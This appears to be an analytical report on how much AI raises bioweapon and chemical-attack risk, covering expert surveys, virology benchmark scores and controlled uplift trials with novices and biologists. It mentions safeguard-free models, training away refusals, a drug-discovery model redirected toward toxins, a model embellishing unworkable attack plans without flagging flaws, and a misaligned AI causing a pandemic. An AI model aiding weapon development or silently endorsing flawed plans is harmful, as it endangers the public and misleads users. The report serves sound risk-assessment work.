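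Comparing two medians can also mislead. Suppose three experts estimate the risk without AI and then with it. The first goes from 0.1% to 1.5%, a fifteenfold increase, the second stays at 0.3%, and the third goes from 5% to 6%, an increase of a fifth. The median rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, as in the study. A headline might then say that "the median expert" thinks AI makes an epidemic five times as likely, although none of the three thinks so.

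Individual experts are uncertain too. The 11 people who reviewed GovAI's estimate of the risk from lone attackers gave ranges as well as best guesses. A typical reviewer put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.1%, with a 90% range from 0.01% to 1%. For a world where AI could coach novices in the laboratory and help them plan an attack, the best guess rose to 0.6%, with a range from 0.1% to 3.3%. The ranges overlap a great deal, so a typical reviewer could easily imagine today's baseline risk being higher than the risk with such AI.

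### "One in five" by 2030

The highest figure comes from a survey by MIT's FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to AI risk research. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

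For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. One of the risks was "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". On average, they gave it a 21.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments took no further precautions against AI risks, and 12% if organisations and governments made cost-effective efforts.

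The 21% covers malware, autonomous weapons and explosives as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a biological attack. Catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy. An expert who expected AI to add more than $100 billion to the cost of cybercrime could give a very high answer without expecting anyone to die.

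Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported this as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", a description that omits financial loss. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), an article about AI leaders' fear of a killer pathogen, cited the survey as giving a 12% chance of catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. These two figures cannot simply be added together because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues explain that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

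The figures are also averages, so a worried minority can raise them a lot. If 15 experts said 5% and five said 69%, the average would be 21% and the median 5%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

Another 2026 survey suggests that the 21% is high even for its broad category. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031. This should be higher than the 21%, which covers only weapons and cyberattacks, because it includes every kind of AI accident or misuse and requires only 50 deaths. Part of the difference may come from comparing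 a median with an average, or a single event with harm that builds up over five years.

That panel did not give a separate probability for biological or chemical attacks. When forecasters described the events they had in mind, they most often mentioned critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks. They mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon and transport accidents less often.

### Who answers and what they count

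All three surveys probably attracted people who were more worried than their colleagues. The institute expected the 2022 biorisk experts to be more concerned about catastrophes than people at an ordinary health-security conference. In the 2025 study, those who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity had already chosen to spend time on the danger. Of the 826 invitations that Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. The other 109 participants came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves.

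Busy specialists may ignore surveys whatever they think, so a low response rate does not prove that the answers are too high. But nobody can correct for any bias without knowing what the people who didn't respond believe. The institute could learn more by paying a random sample of virologists to answer the same questions.

The 2025 question is also hard to interpret because it counts accidents together with attacks. Suppose an expert's 0.3% consists of 0.2% for laboratory accidents and 0.1% for attacks. If AI leaves the risk of accidents unchanged and the total rises fivefold to 1.5%, the risk of attack has risen thirteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.3%. But some of the increase could come from accidents, since an untrained person whom AI has taught to grow a virus might release it by mistake. Governments need to know the split because screening customers does little to prevent accidents at careless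 but legitimate laboratories.

The secrecy that hampers reciprocal scoring also weakens these surveys, because an expert cannot responsibly tell a superforecaster about an easier route to an attack. It also lets bad arguments go unchallenged, since nobody can point out the flaw in a route that an expert will not describe. The published medians do not show whether the arguments experts withheld were more often sound or flawed. Organisers could ask a small group with security clearance to examine the experts' reasons, and publish only whether the group found them convincing.

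Estimates of tiny probabilities depend on how the question is asked. Someone who thinks in whole percentages may write 1% to mean "very unlikely", while a forecaster used to decimals writes 0.01%. This could account for part of the hundredfold gap in extinction estimates. In the 272-person survey, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, even with precautions. That includes overreliance on AI, which ranked only 20th for severity. People who see five boxes may put a few points in each to show that they cannot rule anything out, and five points in the last box means a 5% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

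After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected a wording error in *Introducing LEAP*, its post about another expert panel. The error involved a question that asked people to predict other people's judgements.

### Chemical attacks

None of these surveys gives a separate probability for an AI-enabled chemical attack. The tournament's biological questions and the 2025 study were about pathogens, and the 2026 survey grouped chemical weapons with malware. Lugar's questionnaire of 2004 and 2005 covered chemical attacks separately, but long before language models could have affected the answers.

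If a new survey reused the threshold of 100,000 deaths for chemical attacks, most respondents would probably answer zero or close to it. A threshold of fifty deaths would be more useful, and the yearly count of chemical incidents could serve as a seed question.

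## Tests of AI knowledge, and how well experts foresaw the scores

The experts raised their estimate of the yearly epidemic risk from 0.3% to 1.5% on the assumption that AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Test scores arrive within months, so they show how well the same experts forecast AI progress. It is harder to say what a high score means for the chance of an attack.

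### How the virology test works

SecureBio developed the VCT with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, according to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which typically describe a problem in a virology experiment, often with an image, and list several statements about it. The developers left out explicitly hazardous material. They wanted questions that nobody could answer with an internet search, and many depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words.

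Each question has between four and ten statements, several of which may be true. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, an answer earns credit only if it includes every true statement and no false one. Someone guessing at random therefore has about one chance in 16 on the shortest questions and one in 1,024 on the longest.

This rule makes modest differences in knowledge look large. Suppose a question has seven statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If her mistakes are independent, she will get the whole question right 21% of the time. Someone who judges each statement correctly 91% of the time will do so 52% of the time.

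Virologists and recent AI models score close to those two figures. SecureBio gave about three dozen virologists questions from their own specialities and let them use the internet. They averaged 22.1%, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). By SecureBio's figures, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% in April 2025 and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. In 2026 Hindustan Times reported scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models.

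Model scores above 50% point either to real knowledge or to a leak of the answers. If specialists averaged only 22% because the answer key was wrong or reflected one author's habits, the models would also have scored low unless they had been exposed to the answers.

### Scores of models that anyone can download

Reflection published some of the most recent figures when it released Beam, a model that anyone can download and run. It compared Beam with 12 other downloadable models on four biology tests, running each test three times without tools. For the VCT, it used the 107 questions without images from the July 2026 revision, which has 279 questions instead of the original 322.

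| Test | Subject | Questions | Expert reference | Beam | Best of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 107 | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
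| World-Class Biology | Research problems with written answers | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

The expert reference for the VCT is the score that experts got on it. For the other three tests, the reference is a score that SecureBio says is higher than a typical expert's, so the models' lead over a typical expert on those tests is slightly larger than it looks.

The test had only 107 questions, so chance could easily explain the four-point gap between Beam and the best model, but not the 31-point gap between Beam and the experts. Small technical choices can also change a score. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and the scoring software would have counted those answers as missing if Reflection had not corrected for it.

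The best downloadable model thus roughly matches the range Hindustan Times gave for the latest models, although the questions differ. This matters for safeguards because someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers can try to train away its refusals.

Reflection nevertheless rated Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar downloadable models. This is a reasonable way to judge a single release, since an attacker who could not get Beam would use another model. But if every developer compares its model only with those already available, models can become much more capable without any release earning a worse rating.

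### Easier tests, and agents that do the work

Other biology tests have become too easy to be useful. In one section of LAB-Bench, built by the research organisation FutureHouse, test-takers look for errors that the section's writers introduced into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these resemble the errors people make in practice, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Another test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, apparently intended to help researchers remove dangerous knowledge from models. Ho and Berg compare many of the test's questions to a science quiz.

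AI models scored below human experts on most public tests of this kind in early 2023 and above them by mid-2025. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what the newest models can do that older ones could not. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Many tasks did not distinguish between models because every model answered them correctly, but a set of hard tasks still did. Recent gains were concentrated in hard tasks thought to be relevant to real danger, so the rise in scores does not come only from better performance on easy tasks.

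All of these tests consist of questions. A newer kind sets a computer task for an AI agent, a system that works through many steps with software tools. In BioMysteryBench, Anthropic removes the labels from real biological data, such as where a sample came from, and checks whether an agent can work them out. Vals AI, which publishes comparisons of models, lists Beam in 30th place with 42.6%. A version of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 64.4%, although Beam had done better than DeepSeek V4 Flash on the VCT. Answering virology questions and analysing data therefore seem to be partly separate abilities, and a company that tested only one could misjudge its model.

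The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that major models could reliably produce written protocols for making viruses and bacteria, Hindustan Times reported in December 2025. In the same month, two RAND scientists showed that commercially available models could help with the hardest stage of one virology procedure. These tasks are closer to laboratory work than multiple-choice questions are, but a plan that looks right on paper can still fail in a laboratory.

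### Chemistry

There is much less evidence about chemistry. Ho and Berg plotted models' scores on 11 public tests, and the only one about chemistry was the chemical section of WMDP. It has 408 multiple-choice questions and is as quiz-like as the biology section. By 2025, models were scoring near its ceiling. A chemical counterpart to the VCT, with questions about failed experiments and a published score for specialists, would be more informative.

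The UK AI Security Institute's best-known chemistry result dates from May 2024, when it assessed five unnamed large language models from major developers. Several answered more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. This showed that models already had expert knowledge of chemistry, but not whether they could help someone whose reaction had failed.

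The most famous demonstration in chemistry, from 2022, used an AI drug-discovery model rather than a chatbot. The model normally avoids molecules that it predicts will be toxic, but researchers made it look for them instead. It produced 40,000 candidates in six hours, a figure that MIT Technology Review repeats in the headline of *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a Japanese version of a September 2026 article. The experiment showed that a helpful design tool could be turned towards harm with little effort.

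Nobody made any of the molecules, so their toxicity and whether a chemist could produce them remained predictions. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes the same gap between prediction and use in medicine. Several studies found that protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, a biological AI tool, were less useful for designing drugs than structures measured in experiments.

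Attackers may also not need new molecules. Aum Shinrikyo used a nerve agent that chemists had known about for decades, and its mistakes were in releasing the agent. A list of 40,000 new candidates would not have prevented those mistakes. Such a list would matter more to a state, or to a skilled group that wanted an agent missing from official control lists.

### Forecasts of the virology score

Participants in the 2025 study of AI and epidemic risk also predicted when AI would beat the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. The median answer was after 2030. Most of the experts expected this ability and the others in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute and SecureBio then compared o3 with real teams and found that it already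 matched a top team in April 2025, months after the participants answered. A second ability in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, had probably arrived as well.

A forecaster whose median is 2031 still allows for an earlier date. Suppose she thinks AI has the same chance of reaching the mark each month until it does, and an even chance of reaching it within six years. She should then give about a 4% chance, or roughly one in 26, to its happening in the first four months. The early result reflects poorly on her forecast but could be bad luck.

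The number of experts who made this error does not make it much worse. If 60 people all forecast the same advance in AI too late, their forecasts have been tested only once. The comparison was also slightly loose, because the question was when AI would outperform the best team, whereas the institute reported that o3 could match it. Scores have risen so much since then that this difference hardly matters for a forecast that was wrong by years.

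Some participants may have misjudged what AI could already do more than how it would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute described the result as experts underestimating *current* models. A virologist who had last tried a chatbot in 2023 could easily have believed in early 2025 that AI was far less capable than she was. Showing forecasters the latest scores before they answer would correct that mistake, but they could still misjudge how fast AI improves.

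### Four AI results that came early

The 2022 tournament helps to show whether the VCT forecast was an isolated case. Its 172 questions included several on AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts on four of them with the outcomes. Three were about standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard it reached in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

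| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters much more so. How heavily this should count against them depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, the experts' figures would imply a chance of about one in 500 of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about one in 32,000. The evidence would then favour the experts by a factor of 65.

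But the results were probably not independent. Someone who saw a 10% chance that AI would advance quickly, and expected fast progress to bring all four results, would have given about 10% to each result and to all four together. In that case, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only about 2.5. The true factor is probably between this and the estimate that assumes independence, since the tests measured different skills but the same improvements in language models raised all the scores.

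The experts may also have been more inclined than the superforecasters to expect fast progress in general, which made their forecasts about green technology less accurate. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. People who work on a technology may tend to expect it to advance quickly, and in AI that happened to be right.

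### Accuracy across the whole tournament

By September 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions, on biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Over all 38, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst of the participant groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like the gap between the middle of a class and the third percentile.

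On average, individual forecasters of both kinds did no better than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly. Both rules score well in years without an attack, whatever the true risk, so their success is no reason to think the danger is small.

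The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

Medians improve accuracy because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose the right answer is 100 and five people say 60, 80, 105, 130 and 180. Their answers are wrong by 35 on average, but the median is wrong by only 5. If all five had said between 50 and 80, the median would have been badly wrong too. Most people erred in the same direction about AI, so the median forecast from a larger panel of similar people would have been just as late on the VCT.

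### Why the better record does not settle the dispute

The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A government therefore could not have used accuracy on those questions to choose between the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.8% chance of an engineered catastrophe by 2100 and the biorisk experts' estimate of 3%.

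Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-run questions despite this result. Skill was measured on only 38 questions, so luck affected everyone's score. A strong link between skill and risk estimates would probably have shown up anyway, but a weak one could have been missed. If the true correlation were 0.2 and luck accounted for half of the variation in scores, the correlation in the data would be about 0.14, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero among 169 people.

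This finding weakens the usual argument for accepting the superforecasters' low estimates, which is that they have a good forecasting record. They were no more accurate than the experts overall, and less accurate about AI. But the finding does not support the claim that people who foresaw the progress of AI must also be right about epidemics. Which group is more accurate also varies within this subject. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters did better than the experts at forecasting the results of a laboratory trial of AI assistance.

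A forecaster's reasons are more useful here than her rank. If she gave a low estimate because she thought AI would not match virologists until the 2030s, the VCT result should lead her to raise it. If she gave it because few people want to start an epidemic, or because laboratory work is difficult, she has little reason to change it.

More of the tournament's questions can be scored in 2030. One is how many international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths will have been declared by then, and both groups expected about two. Questions with an eight-year horizon are closer to the long-run ones, but the answer to this one will probably depend mainly on natural outbreaks.

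### From a score to a danger

The experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on the VCT. Whether they also underestimated the danger of misuse depends on how closely VCT scores are related to that danger.

Ho and Berg argue that low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that scores badly is probably of little use to an attacker, but a high score doesn't show that a model would be useful. Suppose one model in ten could seriously help a novice, and that 99% of those models beat the experts on a test, as do 70% of the harmless ones. A model that doesn't beat the experts then has only a 0.4% chance of being dangerous, while beating them raises the chance from 10% to about 14%. Beating the experts becomes even less informative as more harmless models do it.

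Critics argue that a harmless model might pass a knowledge test because, as Peppin and colleagues describe it, information is only an early step in an attack. They wrote in December 2024 that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biology, and that researchers should study the whole chain of steps in an attack instead of concentrating on what models know. The later VCT results counter one version of this criticism, that models only repeat textbooks, but they don't address the objection that knowledge is one step among several.

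Ho and Berg agree that written tests do not measure manual skill or the difficulty of getting into a well-equipped laboratory. But they think sceptics may overrate both obstacles, because virologists who discuss these dangers do not treat manual skill as central, and many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still think Anthropic was largely right to adopt stricter safeguards, because the tests made the danger plausible and nothing ruled it out.

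The format of the VCT may also make the models look better than they would be in practice. Each question describes the problem in an expert's words and lists the possible statements about it. A novice in a laboratory would have to notice that something had gone wrong and decide which details to mention. If he left out the important one, a model that would score 60% on the test could give him useless advice.

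A model's training data may also have included the questions, or discussions of them, which could raise its score. If it had memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions and could answer 40% of the rest, it would score 52%, the same as Beam. SecureBio tries to prevent this by writing questions whose answers are not online. The best check is to compare a model's results on old questions with its results on new ones that only the test's builders have seen, because memorised answers will not help with the new ones. Refusals can lower a score, since a model gets no credit for a VCT question it declines to answer, even if it could have answered correctly.

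SecureBio warns about the danger that its tests measure, so its motives deserve the same scrutiny as the AI companies'. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a speaker describing SecureBio's work said that in the worst case a malicious person or a misaligned AI system (one pursuing goals its makers did not intend) could create a new pandemic. An organisation with that concern might choose questions that make models look impressive, or publicise the comparison with experts more than its limits.

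The VCT's design limits how far SecureBio can influence the scores, because the answer key is fixed and anyone with the questions can repeat the scoring. Companies with a commercial interest in low scores have also obtained high ones. SecureBio has more freedom in choosing the experts and the questions. The same speaker said that each test should measure one specific capability, which is a more modest aim than measuring the danger as a whole. Ho and Berg suggest that tests by outside groups, including SecureBio, may deserve more trust than developers' own tests, because developers have reasons to play down the risk. In June 2025, they found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk.

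*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes an older dispute over whether a model that ranks in the top 1% at a Biology Olympiad offers anything that Google does not. A harder written test like the VCT narrows that disagreement, but it still doesn't measure how well a person could use the answers. According to the Hindustan Times, novices who took the VCT with help from AI models averaged 28%, about half of what the latest models scored alone.

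## Controlled trials of people working with AI

Researchers directly measure how much a model helps people by giving one group the model and another group only the internet, then comparing the results. They have run these trials on written plans, test questions and laboratory work. So far, AI has helped people much more on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work.

### How an uplift trial works

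Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly split them into two groups, one of which uses AI. If volunteers chose their own group, the keenest might all pick AI and do better even if the AI didn't help. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly when the groups are large, but in groups of five or ten, the two best people can easily end up together by chance.

The control group gets internet access because an attacker would have it anyway. If the control group had no resources, the measured benefit of AI would include facts that anyone can find with a search engine. Researchers now have to block the AI-written summaries that search engines show above their results.

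The AI group often uses models whose developers have reduced or removed the safeguards. With ordinary models, a poor result might only reflect refusals, and would show little about what a stolen or downloadable model could do.

Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be irresponsible, so researchers give them a harmless task that requires similar skills. The task also has to match the volunteers' skill level. If nearly everyone in the control group succeeds, AI can raise the success rate only slightly. If nearly everyone in both groups fails, there are too few successes to compare.

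Graders then judge the work without knowing which group produced it. The volunteers do know their group, because they can see whether they have a chatbot. Those without one may be disappointed and make less effort, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. Careful researchers also register their main measure of success before they see any results, so that they cannot pick whichever measure looks most impressive.

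### Plans and test questions

In the first trials, participants planned an attack on paper. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI, but their participants used public models, which often refused to help. The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. AI raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Models have since improved so much that these results are mainly of historical interest.

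*Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) compared seven AI developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, apparently without counting OpenAI's older study. Anthropic had given two groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

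*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, the longest of which allowed 13 hours of work. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI also beat the experts, who had the internet but no AI.

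A large ratio can come from a low starting point. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, the novices got about 5% right without AI and 17% with it, so they still got most questions wrong. The ratio of those two rates is only 3.4, so the published figure of 4.16 probably comes from a statistical model rather than simple division.

The comparison was also not fully randomised. Ten people without scientific backgrounds took the written tests, each alternating between working with and without AI. This prevents differences in ability between groups from distorting the result, but the result still depends on ten people. Most of them were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for correct answers. As Zhang and colleagues point out, they had little reason to cheat, but also little reason to persist with a hard question when they had no help. The other 47 participants, who had technical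 backgrounds, did the programming tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition.

The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. Uplift could therefore grow if people learn to use the models better, even if the models themselves don't improve. Refusals do not seem to have held the novices back much, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

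### Biologists with doctorates

When Anthropic assessed its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it ran two trials with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons or biodefence. In one, 12 biologists with the model and six with only the internet had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for making a virus that is difficult to produce. Scientists had already published the method, so the task did not require a new discovery.

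Graders marked the protocols out of 96 points. The biologists with AI averaged about 61 points (64%), and those without it averaged about 36 (37%). The difference was statistically significant despite the small groups.

The graders also checked 18 critical points where a single mistake would make the whole procedure fail. The AI-assisted protocols had 4.3 such mistakes on average, and the best had two, so none would have worked as written. A protocol that scores 64% may therefore seem much closer to success than it is. It could still save time for an expert who could find and correct the mistakes. Anthropic also warned that even a perfect protocol would leave a lot to do, because specialists also find the laboratory work difficult.

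Groups this small are too small to compare models reliably. Biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 fatal mistakes, while those using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The newer model may have been no worse, since each group had only ten people and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Mythos Preview working alone, with extra software tools, averaged 4.0 fatal mistakes over five runs, so the biologists who worked with it seem to have added little.

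In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Anthropic described no control group. Outside graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In some cases the model added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without flagging the problem. Experts in the field, by contrast, could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, so the model had not replaced their expertise.

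Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a later model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. This was the company's judgement, not a measured difference between two groups. In September Anthropic reported an exercise with the next version, Mythos 5.1, in which five PhD biologists each worked with a specialist in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored only slightly higher than the three that did not, and the best of those three beat one of the plant disease teams on every measure.

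This study had only five teams and no group without AI, so it is weak evidence that AI can make up for missing expertise. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said the task would have been impossible without the model, but such opinions are a poor substitute for a control group. Over the eight weeks of the largest laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had helped.

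### Eight weeks in a laboratory

That trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

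Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff taught them safety but nothing about the tasks or the equipment, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Before the assignment, all 153 participants received four hours of training in using such models.

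Participants attempted five tasks. Three of them, the "core tasks", represent the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers kept the tasks separate and used harmless materials. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the virus in the last core task cannot reproduce by itself and is generally simpler to build than influenza. Staff mixed the two groups' samples before testing them, so the people measuring the results did not know which group each sample came from.

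The registered measure of success was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without AI (6.6%) did so. The table shows the success rates for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
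| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. If it had made no difference, there would still have been about a 6% chance of a gap at least this large in its favour. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI and 62% of those without it succeeded, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for this. If AI had no effect on any task, four independent tests would still have a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result.

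The AI group also got further with tasks that it didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. The 21 results aren't independent, because a person who never starts a task misses every step in it, but they suggest that AI helped people get started.

The researchers combined the five tasks in a statistical model. They decided to do this only after so few people had finished, so the result deserves less weight than a planned analysis would. The model estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% chance that the true figure was between 0.74 and 2.62. The estimated chance that AI helped at all was 85.5%. For completing the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

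The trial was funded in part by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up, and by Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. The Forum might prefer reassuring results and Sentinel Bio alarming ones. Neither had authority over the design, and the blind grading and advance registration left little room for anyone to influence the main result.

### How large an effect the trial could detect

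The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They sized the trial assuming that 18.8% would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, in which case about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of a statistically significant result. With only nine successes in total, the trial was much less sensitive than planned.

How much less can be worked out from the 6.6% base. If the true success rate were 22% with AI and 6.6% without it, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the error due to luck) would be:

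√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 76) ≈ 5.5 percentage points

The true difference of 15.4 points is 2.8 standard errors. The observed difference must be at least about 1.6 standard errors to be significant in the researchers' one-sided test. The trial would therefore miss the effect if chance reduced the observed difference by more than 1.1 standard errors, which happens about 13% of the time. The researchers used a stricter version of the test, suited to small counts, which raises the risk of missing the effect to almost 20%. The trial could thus reliably detect a rise only if it reached roughly 22%, more than three times the base rate.

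A doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would be only 1.4 standard errors, so the trial would have missed it more often than not. Hong and colleagues similarly calculate a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would have needed more than 250 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate.

The trial had low power and its result was not significant at the 5% level, but it is still informative because slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. Using the base rate that best fits the data in each case, that result is about 18 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it quadruples the chance of success, and about 2.6 times as likely as if it doubles that chance. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the largest effects that experts had predicted and weak evidence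 against a doubling. A doubling could matter a great deal, since twice as many attempts would succeed if nothing else changed.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had the opposite problem, because its task proved too easy. The researchers asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 26% of the time.

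After a second attempt, four of the five participants with AI had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that three of the five in the control group had succeeded, but they also write that only one more person in that group did so, which would bring the total to two. Specialists helped participants who got stuck, so these rates don't show what novices can do on their own.

The researchers concluded that future studies should watch closely how people use AI instead of aiming for statistical significance. In their own early sessions, for example, they saw a version of ChatGPT that could process video and sound repeatedly tell people to press a red button on equipment that had none. An expert would ignore such advice, but a novice might spend an hour looking for the button. But observation alone cannot show whether AI helps people more than it hinders them on average, which requires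 a comparison with enough participants.

### Poor skills or poor advice

Models that outscored virologists on written tests made little difference to how well novices performed in the laboratory. One explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and other historians of weapons programmes argue that this lack was one of the main obstacles even for well-funded states, because scientists learned much of what they needed by working alongside experienced colleagues, and written instructions could not replace this. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also describes limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts.

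Some researchers at SecureBio and RAND think this barrier is overrated, and one SecureBio essay calls it a myth. They argue that a novice does not have to become a master, and may become good enough by describing a failed attempt and getting advice on the next one. On this view, the advice from 2025 models was not yet good enough, and better models could produce much more uplift.

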